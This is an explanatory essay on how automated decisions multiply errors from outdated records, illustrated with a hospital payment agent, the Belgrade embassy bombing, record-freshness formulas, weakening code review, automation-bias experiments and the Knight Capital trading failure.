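# How fast automated decisions turn outdated data into serious errors

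## Outdated data, automated decisions and slack

Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and armies base many of their decisions on records, such as a person's address or what a building is used for. The official or program making the decision acts as if the record were true. These records are usually upstream data, meaning that another team, system or organisation made them before the deciding system received them. Whoever acts on upstream data rarely sees the thing it describes, and so depends on other people to have kept it up to date.

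When a decision took days, a person had some chance of noticing an old or damaged record before it caused harm. Automation leaves less time for that. How much this matters became an urgent question after US forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, reportedly because a targeting database still classed the building as military.

Here, a model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input into an output, such as a prediction or text. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. A pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, copies and reshapes it, and delivers it to whatever acts on it.

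### One record, from a phone call to a payment

Suppose a hospital sends its sheets to a firm called Marlow Laundry. On 4 March 2024 a clerk in the hospital's finance office phones the laundry, and the bookkeeper there reads out a bank account number. That call is the observation, and it is the only time in this example that anyone checks the hospital's information against reality.

The next day the clerk types the number into the hospital's supplier file. Every night a program copies the file into a second store the hospital set up for fast reading. When an invoice arrives, a payment agent looks up Marlow in the second store and passes the invoice and the bank details to a model, which decides whether the invoice is payable. If the model approves it, the agent instructs the bank to pay, and the money leaves within seconds.

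The supplier file is the hospital's authoritative database, meaning the store whose contents an organisation treats as official. Engineers often call it a system of record, which The Open Group's *System of Record* defines as a system that contains or controls authoritative source data. That definition doesn't specify what makes data authoritative, but an older US Defense Department list of terms, the *DT 12 COI Glossary*, defines an authoritative source as one that its community of users recognises as valid or trusted. Authority in this sense depends on the users, and the hospital can go on trusting its supplier file long after an entry in it has become false.

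In June 2026 the laundry's owner sells the business. The buyer opens a new bank account, but nobody updates the hospital's file. The old account stays open in the laundry's name, controlled by the seller, who is close to bankruptcy. When an invoice arrives on 1 October, the agent pays the seller instead of the buyer.

Nothing about the record would have looked wrong that morning. The account number had the right number of digits and was in the right field, and the copy the agent read was a few hours old. Someone may even have corrected the laundry's postcode in January, which would have given the entry in the supplier file a 2026 date as well.

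A record can be well formed, recently copied and false. Snodgrass's *Temporal Databases* separates valid time, the period during which a fact was true in reality, from transaction time, the period during which the fact was stored in the database. TDWI's *What Is Temporal Data Modeling* (2026) makes the same distinction. The valid time of Marlow's old account number ended in June 2026, but its transaction time began on 5 March 2024 and was still running in October. Snodgrass calls the two dimensions "orthogonal", so you can't infer a date on one from a date on the other. A copy made last night has a new transaction time but the same valid time as the original.

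Most databases do not keep both kinds of time. They hold what Snodgrass calls a snapshot, a single current state, and each change overwrites the old value. A bitemporal database keeps both, so an auditor can see what account number was believed correct in May and when the error was discovered. It would not have prevented the error in the payment to Marlow, because somebody still has to find out about the sale and enter the date the old number stopped being correct.

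The agent needed a third quantity, the age of the record, which is the time since anyone last checked it against reality. On 1 October the age of Marlow's account number was almost 31 months. Neither the nightly copy nor the new postcode reduced it. No timestamp in the system gives this age unless the hospital records the date of the last check in a separate field.

### Three faults

The Marlow entry is a stale record, meaning it was true when the clerk wrote it but no longer is. Nobody mistyped anything and no program failed.

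Inputs can also be corrupted, meaning that something damages or falsifies the data on its way to the system. This can happen by accident, as when a spreadsheet strips the leading zero from an account number. It can also be deliberate, and supplier payments are a common target. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Payment diversion fraud* (2026), guidance for finance staff in the English health service, describes the usual method. The fraudster uses public contract records, social media, hacked email or a corrupt employee to learn which suppliers a hospital pays regularly. He then poses as a supplier, gives the finance office new bank details and presses it to act quickly, often at the year-end or in the summer holidays, when staff are busy or away. Once the office updates the record, later payments go to him "unnoticed". Sometimes he first asks the office to change the supplier's telephone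 number, so that a clerk who rings to confirm the new bank details reaches him instead.

Guarding against one of these two faults makes the other more likely, because the honest letter from Marlow's new owner and the forged one look much alike to a clerk. An office that accepts changes readily will have few stale records but will be easy to defraud. Making every change difficult reduces fraud, but records will become outdated because some genuine changes will never get through.

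The last of the three faults, and the most frustrating, is that a correction exists in a place the decision-maker never reads. Suppose the buyer of the laundry did write to the hospital in July, and the purchasing department filed the letter in its contracts system. The hospital now has the right account number, but the payment agent reads only the nightly copy of the supplier file, which isn't connected to the contracts system.

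The best-known case of an unread correction long predates AI agents. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav procurement headquarters. According to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a March 2026 essay on the history of military targeting, analysts had a street address for the headquarters but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from three outdated maps and were off by 440 metres. The embassy had recently moved to the site they chose. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities did not include it.

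The extensive review process failed, the CIA later said, mainly because the databases of three separate defence bodies did not contain the embassy's correct location. The official American explanation, in the Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015), likewise lists the databases among three basic failures, along with a severely flawed method of locating the target and a review that detected neither mistake. From the military's perspective, the record was simply out of date. The case is unusual because the government already had the correct location, so the record could have been corrected by a telephone call to the right department as well as by more diligent updating by the database's own staff.

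### Slack, and what automation does to it

Slack here means spare time, staff or capacity that lets someone notice an error before it does harm. Organisation theorists use the term more broadly. *Cut them some slack* (van de Baan, Hameleers and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Cyert and March, who defined slack as the difference between an organisation's resources and the payments it must make to hold itself together. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* (Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues, 2023) adopts Bourgeois's later definition of slack as a "cushion" of actual or potential resources that lets an organisation adapt to pressure. It can consist of workers on standby, redundant equipment or generous time margins. According to the paper, slack helps by reducing the spread of variation from one part of a system to the next.

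Before the agent arrived, the hospital's finance office had several sources of slack. One was a clerk who had dealt with Marlow for years and had heard from the van driver that the firm had changed hands. The overnight hold gave anyone with a doubt about fifteen hours to pull a payment out, because the office approved payments in the afternoon and the bank collected the file the next morning. Every payment also needed a second signature from a manager.

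Only the signature was meant to catch mistakes. The hold existed because the bank took one file a day, and the clerk's knowledge was a by-product of long service. Marczyk and colleagues point out that not all slack is designed, and give the example of a child's inflatable toy that serves as a buoy when somebody is drowning.

Guidance on payment fraud aims to replace some of this luck with procedure. NHS National Services Scotland advises finance staff to confirm a change of bank details with the supplier, preferably through a known, named contact, and line managers to check the steps taken before authorising it. The National Anti-Fraud Network's *Bank Mandate Fraud Guidance Document* recommends dual control, with a senior colleague reviewing the work. Staff make these checks when somebody asks for a change. A stale record is one for which no request arrived, so a hospital could follow all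 of this advice and still pay the wrong account on 1 October.

When the agent takes over, the hospital deliberately removes the overnight hold, because prompt payment is one reason it bought the agent. It also deliberately removes the second signature, at least for routine sums, because managers' time is expensive. It loses the clerk's knowledge by accident. No project plan listed that knowledge as a control, so nobody decided to give it up; she moved to other work and stopped seeing the invoices. The loss of the hold was also partly accidental, since the hospital meant to end the delay but probably never considered that it would lose the chance to notice something during it.

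Artificial Bureaucracy argues that this is how organisations generally lose their informal checks. Formal procedures work only because people inside them interpret the rules and notice unusual cases, but an organisation that wants to appear governed by rules cannot admit to relying on such judgment. It therefore leaves the judgment unrecorded, and anyone who mistakes it for inefficiency can remove it. The argument is persuasive about the clerk but less so about slack in general, some of which is waste. Marczyk and colleagues warn that people can come to over-trust extra safety barriers. A manager who signs two hundred payments an hour, assuming the clerk has checked them, would be an example. Van de Baan and colleagues, who studied Dutch hospitals from 2017 to 2021, found a U-shaped relation between staffing levels and staff turnover, which suggests that more slack is not always better, although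 they did not measure errors.

Automation can also add checks. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority recommends Confirmation of Payee, a real-time test of whether the name on a bank account matches the intended payee. An agent can run it on every payment. The check would stop many of the fraudster's diversions if his account is in another name, but it would pass a payment to Marlow's old account, which is still in the laundry's name.

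### The claim and its rival

The claim that speed is to blame has two parts, and one can be true without the other. The first is that speed reduces the checking each decision gets. The second is that speed increases the number of wrong actions taken before anyone notices.

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, the international lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that a faster tempo leaves less time for deliberation and cross-checking. Outdated intelligence inside an automated workflow can then produce large numbers of potentially unlawful targeting decisions before anyone can carry out the verification that the law requires. They argue that friction "is not inefficiency", because it gives people room to verify and doubt.

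Some evidence for the first part comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Artificial Bureaucracy cites a study by US Air Force officer John Fyfe of an air operations centre where British and American officers led different shifts. The British-led shifts were slower to approve strikes, and they had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. But the British officers also worked under tighter rules of engagement, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of time.

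The second part is easiest to see in the finance office. Suppose the hospital has a backlog of 400 unpaid laundry invoices, and Marlow's new owner rings to complain two weeks after the first misdirected payment. By then, clerks who clear 50 invoices a week will have misdirected about 100 payments, while an agent that clears the backlog in a morning will have misdirected all 400. The detection time, which runs from the first wrong action until someone stops or corrects the system, is two weeks in both cases. Without a backlog, if the clerks and the agent both kept up with invoices as they arrived, the agent's speed would not add to the number of misdirected payments.

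The rival view blames the database and treats speed as incidental. Albergotti (2026) puts it most plainly in a news article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which relies on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. In his account, people failed to notice changes in satellite images and missed public information or failed to add it to the target database. A machine that can take in far more material than human analysts might have caught the error. Applied to the laundry case, this view implies that a correct account number would have prevented any harm from the agent's speed, and that a better agent would have read the letter in the contracts system.

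The Belgrade bombing supports this view. It involved no AI agent, and reviewers who consulted three databases found the same gap in each, so more time with those databases would presumably have revealed nothing. But the evidence is mixed, because the campaign's commander was demanding two thousand targets and his staff were under pressure to supply them. The little slack that remained on the night of the strike was not enough. Artificial Bureaucracy recounts that an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts, but could not put a concern into words when someone asked him about collateral damage.

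Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, and Albergotti concedes that automation could "make deadly errors at scale". The two sides disagree about what would have happened otherwise. If the hospital had kept the false account number but restored the overnight hold, would anyone have used those fifteen hours to find out about the sale? That depends on whether someone in the building had information missing from the database and saw the payment.

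## How the age of data and the speed of decisions multiply errors

A rough calculation can separate the harm caused by old data from the harm caused by fast decisions. The first step is to estimate how many records have become false, and the second is to count the decisions based on them before somebody stops the system.

### The chance that a record is out of date

Suppose facts of one kind, such as suppliers' bank accounts, change at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year. If λ is 0.02, about two accounts in a hundred change in a year. "At random" means that a change is as likely in one week as in any other, however long the account has lasted. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), which studies programs that revisit web pages to look for changes, describes it as the most standard assumption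 in that field.

Two Stanford computer scientists, Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out what the assumption implies for a local copy of a source that changes without notice. Take a record that somebody last checked A years ago, and cut those A years into n short slices. The chance that the fact changes in any one slice is about λA/n, so the chance that it survives the slice is 1 − λA/n. To be true today it must have survived all n slices, which has a chance of (1 − λA/n)^n. As the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−λA), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the record is out of date is whatever remains:

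1 − e^(−λA)

If λ is 2% a year and A is five years, λA is 0.1 and the chance that the record is false is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because an account that changes twice still makes only one record false. At the same λ, the hospital's 31-month-old entry for Marlow Laundry had about a 5% chance of being false.

Most offices hold records of many ages. If staff review every record once every I years on a rolling basis, the ages are spread evenly between zero and I. The average share still true is therefore the survival chance e^(−λt), added up over every age t from 0 to I and divided by I. The sum is an integral, which comes to (1 − e^(−λI))/λ, so the average is:

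(1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

For λ = 2% and a review every five years, this gives 95.2%. About 4.8% of the records are therefore false at any moment, half the share among records about to be reviewed. If staff check records only as often as the facts change (λI = 1), 63% are still true. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated that keeping 80% of a copy true requires checking it about twice as often as the facts change.

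They also studied how to divide a limited number of checks among records that change at different speeds. Checking every record equally often kept more of them current than checking each in proportion to its rate of change. In one example, five items change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and only five checks a day are possible in total. The schedule that keeps the most items current never checks the fastest-changing one, because it would go out of date again almost at once. That makes sense for a search engine, where the aim is to have as many pages right as possible, but a hospital would be unwise to check patients' drug doses the same way.

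### Measured rates

Home addresses are less stable than an account number that changes at 2% a year. In *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale*, Chaudhary (2026) used North Carolina's 2016 voter register to build a file of who lived with whom for 3.6 million people in 60 counties. Chaudhary then compared the file with later registers, matching voters by their permanent identification numbers. The table gives the results for voters who were still registered. The last column shows what e^(−λA) predicts for households if λ is a constant 20% a year.

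| Years since 2016 | Voter still at stored address | Stored household exactly right | Household prediction at constant 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 74% | 45% | 45% |
| 6 | 67% | 38% | 30% |
| 8 | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 55% | 30% | 14% |

The address column corresponds to a λ of 6% to 7.5% a year, so roughly 30% of five-year-old addresses would be wrong. Household records go out of date much faster because a record stops being exactly right as soon as one person leaves, dies, moves in or reaches voting age, even if the voter in question has never moved.

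The constant-rate formula fits the household figures closely for four years and then overestimates how many entries are out of date. A likely reason is that unstable households break up early, so the entries still right after six years mostly belong to households that seldom change. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, found a similar pattern in the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles, where the longer a value had stood, the less likely editors were to replace it. Entries in the summary boxes beside articles typically lasted about ten years, while opening sentences lasted about six weeks. These lifetimes measure edits, and an editor can rewrite a sentence that was true, but the difference is still a good reason to distrust any single λ for a whole database. *Metrics for Measuring Data Quality* (Heinrich, Kaiser and Klier, 2007), which applies the exponential formula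 to customer records, gives each field its own "decline rate" because some fields go out of date faster than others.

The North Carolina addresses probably went out of date faster than the table suggests. A voter's move appears in the register only when the voter re-registers. The register shows about 6% of people moving each year, while a Census Bureau survey finds that about 14% of the state's adults move. Part of the gap is because registered voters differ from other adults, and the rest is moves that officials recorded late or never.

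The people running a system may not notice this decay. After eight years, Chaudhary's file still contained the current address of 83% of the registered voters, but it listed exactly the right household for only 32% of the voters whose address it contained. An organisation that judged the file by its share of successful look-ups would have thought it was reasonably accurate.

### Delivery delay and the time since the last check

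Network engineers measure how old a monitor's data is by its age of information. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012) asked in *Real-time status* how often a source such as an environmental sensor should send updates to its monitor. A survey by Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), *Age of Information*, defines the age at time t as t − u(t), where u(t) is the timestamp of the freshest update the monitor has received. If a sensor takes a reading at noon and it arrives two seconds later, the age on arrival is two seconds. The age then grows by one second every second until a fresher reading arrives.

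A source that sends updates as fast as it can may leave the monitor with older information than one that sends fewer, because the updates pile up in a queue and are already old when they arrive. Sending fewer can help until the gaps between updates become the larger problem. One remedy, in *The Age of Information* (2016), is to move the newest update to the front of the queue and discard the older ones it passes.

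A sensor timestamps each reading as it takes it, so the age of its information is the time since it last observed the world. Business records often lack such a timestamp. On 1 October, the Marlow entry's age of information was a few hours, measured from the timestamp on the nightly copy. The last real check was the clerk's phone call, 941 days earlier. Cho and Garcia-Molina define "age" differently, as the time since the source changed, which stays at zero while the copy is correct. By their definition, the entry was three or four months old, counting from the sale of the business.

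Delivery delay is the part of those 941 days that data spends moving from where it was recorded to where a decision-maker reads it. Replacing the hospital's nightly copy with an instantaneous one would remove less than a day. At λ = 2%, that would lower the chance of a false account number by about 0.005 percentage points.

In the voter data, a newly built household file also reproduced the register's out-of-date entries. The file was built from the register on the day of the test and agreed with it almost perfectly. But when Chaudhary corrected the register for people who had probably left their listed address, the same file was right for only 73% to 89% of households, depending on the correction.

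American law sets separate limits on delivery delay and the age of the record for health insurers' directories, which list the doctors a patient may see. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Misdirected*, an insurer must update a listing within two business days of hearing about a change from a physician, and must verify its directories at least every 90 days even if no one has reported a change.

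In practice, the 90-day rule has not worked very well. Pennsylvania's insurance department commissioned a survey in which callers tested directory entries. About 62% of the 1,802 entries they found wrong in 2022 were still wrong in late 2023 and early 2024 (BenefitsPRO, 2024). For providers whose entries remained wrong, the two calls were an average of 540 days apart, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Persistence of Provider Directory Inaccuracies*. Using I = 90 days in the freshness formula would therefore make these directories look far fresher than they are. The value of I should be the interval at which somebody actually finds and corrects the errors, whatever the rules require.

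Faster delivery of data helps when the facts change quickly. If a hospital pharmacy's stock of a drug changes once an hour on average, a copy of the count updated every 24 hours is right about 4% of the time, and one updated every six minutes is right about 95% of the time. Both figures assume that the pharmacy's own count is right.

It also helps when somebody upstream has already learned of the change. A link between the hospital's contracts system and its payment agent would have delivered the new owner's letter in seconds. Similarly, a household voter file rebuilt from the register every year was right for about 80% of its matches in 2024, compared with 33% for the file left untouched since 2016, because voters had kept reporting their moves. But rebuilding could not add moves that nobody had reported.

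### Wrong actions before anyone stops the system

Let r be the number of decisions a system makes per day and q the share of them that rest on false records. Let c be the share of those bad decisions that someone catches before they take effect, and T the detection time in days. Over T days the system makes r × T decisions. A fraction q of these rest on false records, and a fraction 1 − c of those get through. The expected number of wrong actions is therefore:

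W = r × q × (1 − c) × T

Suppose an office last checked its records five years ago and λ is 2%, so q is about 9.5%. The staff make 20 decisions a day, catch 80% of the bad ones, and need five days to discover that something is wrong. W is then 20 × 0.095 × 0.2 × 5, or about 2. If an automated system takes over with the same records, it might make 2,000 decisions a day. Checking tends to weaken as the pace rises, so suppose it now catches only 20% of the bad decisions. If it still takes five days to discover the problem, W is 2,000 × 0.095 × 0.8 × 5, or about 760.

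This 400-fold rise combines a factor of 100 from the higher rate of decisions with a factor of 4 from the lost checking. In five days the office made 100 decisions and got about 1.9% of them wrong, while the system made 10,000 and got about 7.6% wrong. A person whose case came up was therefore four times as likely to get a wrong decision. The factor of 100 reflects only the larger number of decisions, and most of the additional decisions were correct.

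As with the laundry invoices, the volume matters only if there are enough cases to decide. With only 100 waiting, the system would make between seven and eight mistakes compared with the office's two, and the lost checking would account for the whole difference. If the organisation takes on more cases because each now takes so little effort to decide, the full factor of 100 applies.

Suppose next that somebody can detect the problem and stop the system within ten minutes. Ten minutes is about 0.007 of a day, so for a system that runs around the clock, W falls from 760 to about 1, even though the records are just as old and the system is just as fast. If detection still took five days, getting the same result from newer data alone would require every record to be no more than about two days old.

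The formula multiplies its terms together, so it can't settle the dispute over whether to blame the speed or the database. Albergotti in effect points out that if q is zero, W is zero at any speed. That is true, but W is also zero if c is 1, and it becomes small if T does. The formula can help an organisation decide which term is cheapest to change, and on these numbers T looks attractive because it can be reduced so much.

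Something has to detect the error, however. In the laundry example, it took a telephone call from the unpaid new owner, and a faster computer at the hospital would not have made that call come sooner. The formula also holds only if detection stops the whole system. After a complaint about one supplier, the finance office may correct that supplier's record and carry on, while all the other false records in the file continue to cause errors.

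### Where the averages mislead

Changes often come in bunches. When a bank reorganises its branches, many account numbers can become wrong on the same day, which a λ estimated from quiet years would not predict. The voter register also changes unevenly. Between fourteen months and two years after a file was built, the share of households exactly right fell by about 18 percentage points if the period ended in a presidential election and by 8 to 12 points if it did not. Chaudhary suggests, without testing it, that people re-register in bursts around elections. If so, many of the moves happened earlier, and the register recorded them together around the election.

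Errors also occur together when many decisions use the same record. Ballou, Wang and colleagues (1994), in *Modeling Information Manufacturing Systems to Determine Information Product Quality*, compare databases with factory inventories and note that a factory uses up its stock, whereas "stored data can be reused indefinitely". One false entry can therefore cause errors in any number of decisions. If all 10,000 of the system's decisions in those five days depend on a single five-year-old record, there is a 90.5% chance that the record is true and nothing goes wrong, and a 9.5% chance that it is false and about 8,000 wrong actions get through. The average is still 760 wrong actions, but no actual week would come close to that number. The checks may also fail together, because a reviewer who believes a false record once will probably believe it every time. However, 8,000 simultaneous mistakes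 are hard to overlook, so they might be detected sooner.

The quantity q can also differ a good deal from the share of records that are false, because q is a share of decisions and some records are used in more decisions than others. If a welfare office deals most often with people who move house a lot, the addresses it uses will be wrong more often than the addresses it holds overall.

W gives wrong actions equal weight, whether they are letters sent to an old address or bombs dropped on the wrong building. It also excludes the first wrong action, because detection time starts with that action. A hospital that misdirects one payment and stops within ten minutes can probably limit the loss to a few invoices. After an air strike on the wrong building, quick detection can spare the next target, but it can't undo the harm to people in the building already hit.

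## What happens to human checking when decisions speed up

In the worked example above, the office's staff caught 80% of their bad decisions and the automated system that took over caught 20%. Few organisations know their real catch rates, because uncaught mistakes usually go uncounted. Better evidence exists on how checking changes when work arrives faster, mostly from software companies, armed forces and trading firms.

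### How review weakens

A reviewer who spends a seven-hour day on 20 decisions has 21 minutes for each. If the number rises to 2,000 and nobody hires more reviewers, each decision gets less than 13 seconds. That is enough time to see that an account number has the right number of digits, but not to call the supplier to confirm it. Reviewers therefore first drop the checks that compare a record with reality, which are the most likely to find an outdated record.

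A milder version of this happened at one software company, where in June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

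The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't show how attentive the remaining reviewers were. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while roughly doubling the number they approved without comment.

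Sometimes the organisation also cuts the number of people involved. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI software for identifying targets. Twenty people using it could match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probably few of the two thousand had the job of questioning target records, but any of them, like the hospital's clerk, might have known something that was missing from the database.

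Reviewers who are short of time also read summaries instead of the material itself. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the software developers studied used AI to understand code changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. It also reports that 89% checked whether an AI tool's comments on a change were valid. Developers can check this by reading the code. But if a supplier's record contains a false account number, checking a summary against the record only confirms that both contain the same number.

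Finally, a reviewer may assume that the machine has already done the checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes examined by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%, so a human would usually be looking at a change that AI had already reviewed. It is hard to tell whether this made people less careful. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most changes written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. When developers used AI, those who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members of the project. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. Reviewers may have trusted the tool, or the developers who did not own the code may have taken on easier tasks.

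*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives reason for caution about such comparisons. It examined public code from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The review rate for changes with a trace of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. Among the contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate dropped below 30%. But it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so some of the people who now automate the most were evidently already working with little review.

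### Tight coupling and the operator's impossible task

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general account of why delay matters. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, his theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that neither designers nor operators expected, so several small failures can combine to defeat the safeguards. Perrow's book, quoted in *when accidents are normal*, defines tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The steps in a tightly coupled system follow one another immediately and in a fixed order, and an operator who sees something odd can't pause the process to investigate.

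At Three Mile Island, four failures happened at once, though the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not understood what was wrong. In a faster accident, that person would have arrived too late to help.

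According to Perrow, loosely coupled systems often have unplanned buffers, while the buffers in tightly coupled systems have to be designed in. The hospital lost its unplanned buffers when it automated its payments, and it now has only the checks it deliberately builds.

The rest of Perrow's theory fits the hospital less well, because a payment chain is fairly simple, more like an assembly line than a reactor. He would have classed one false account number as a component failure, which is much more common than his "normal" accidents and easier to prevent. But a simple system can still be tightly coupled, as he considered dams to be. Nobody can isolate a failed component of a dam before others fail, and the same is true of a false record that an agent uses hundreds of times in a morning.

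While Perrow studied whole systems, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) considered the person left to supervise an automated process such as a chemical plant. She observed that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, and then rely on people to notice when the automation fails. Research on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

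Supervisors also lose the knowledge they need. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that preparation. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. A hospital could lose knowledge in a similar way when the last clerk who knew the suppliers retires.

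Bainbridge argued that supervising a computer can be "an impossible task". If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, no human can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and has no good basis for doing so if the company installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate.

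The argument is strongest when the computer's reasoning is what makes a decision hard to check. A stale record is different because a person who knows that the laundry has been sold can reject the payment without following the agent's calculations, as long as the money has not already been sent.

Bainbridge concluded that if a human must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate the human can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

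*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that draws mostly on other people's studies of industrial plants and cockpits. In one of those studies, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. This result counts against adding a human check to everything.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A person may follow the machine's wrong advice, or do nothing because the machine has raised no alert. Stale records can lead to both mistakes, since the payment agent recommends paying Marlow's old account and gives no warning.

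Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reported an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers measured both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, while those who knew almost nothing about it were slightly inclined to distrust it.

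Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample of the public. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust and distrust. Their training in military decisions and in AI may explain the difference, although the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those invited. They answered a survey for a little course credit, and an officer in an operations centre at three in the morning might do worse.

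Neither experiment compared people in a hurry with people who had plenty of time. The results therefore show something about who trusts a machine too much, but not whether a faster pace makes them trust it more, which the argument against speed depends on. Kahn and colleagues list pressure to decide quickly among the reasons to expect automation bias in officers, but their comparison does not test its effect.

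Haste can also lead people to reject correct information from an automated system. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

A machine's reliability seems to matter too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for anyone checking old records. At the 2% rate of change used earlier, a five-year-old file of bank accounts is still about 90% correct, so a reviewer will usually find that the agent was right and will learn to expect it.

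### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its errors on 1 August 2012 are among the clearest examples of an automated system acting faster than the people watching it could respond, although they began with old code rather than outdated data. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm.

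In late July 2012, Knight's staff began installing new code on the eight servers that broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the function. The new code reused the on-off signal that had once started Power Peg.

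When the signal came on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly and the eighth began trading without a limit. The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the servers sending them never received that information, just as the decision-maker in Marlow's case never saw the letter about the new bank account.

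Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's computers sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The first email came almost an hour and a half before the market opened, which was enough time for an engineer to inspect eight servers.

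After the market opened, senior staff could see large positions building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, could not stop the trading and fell behind when volumes were high. Engineers then tried to fix the system while it was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Like Bainbridge's operator, they had to act before they understood what the process was doing.

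The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", and that a simple second look at the installation could have prevented the incident. Both conclusions seem right. A human check would have worked in the days before 1 August, or in the 89 minutes before the market opened. Once trading began, only an automatic stop would have been quick enough. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions had built up at an even pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in roughly a second.

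### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automatic stops also have drawbacks, as became clear in the American markets two years earlier. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, prices of shares and share-index futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) fell steeply, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. During the fall, many trading firms' automated systems paused because the data looked wrong. Pausing is a sensible precaution, since a sudden drop may mean that a price feed has broken, and a firm that trades on false prices can ruin itself.

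On this occasion the prices were real. The firms that paused to protect themselves from a possible data error had been supplying many of the standing offers to buy and sell that other traders relied on. When they withdrew at the same time, they made the crash worse, because the market lost much of its liquidity, the ability to trade promptly without moving the price very far. People who still wanted to sell found hardly any buyers, and some shares changed hands for a cent.

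The futures exchange also paused trading, with a better result. According to testimony from CME Group, which runs the exchange, an automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds so that more buyers and sellers could come in. The market reopened with buyers offering 1,056.50, and the price rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4%, over the next three minutes. The price might have recovered without the pause.

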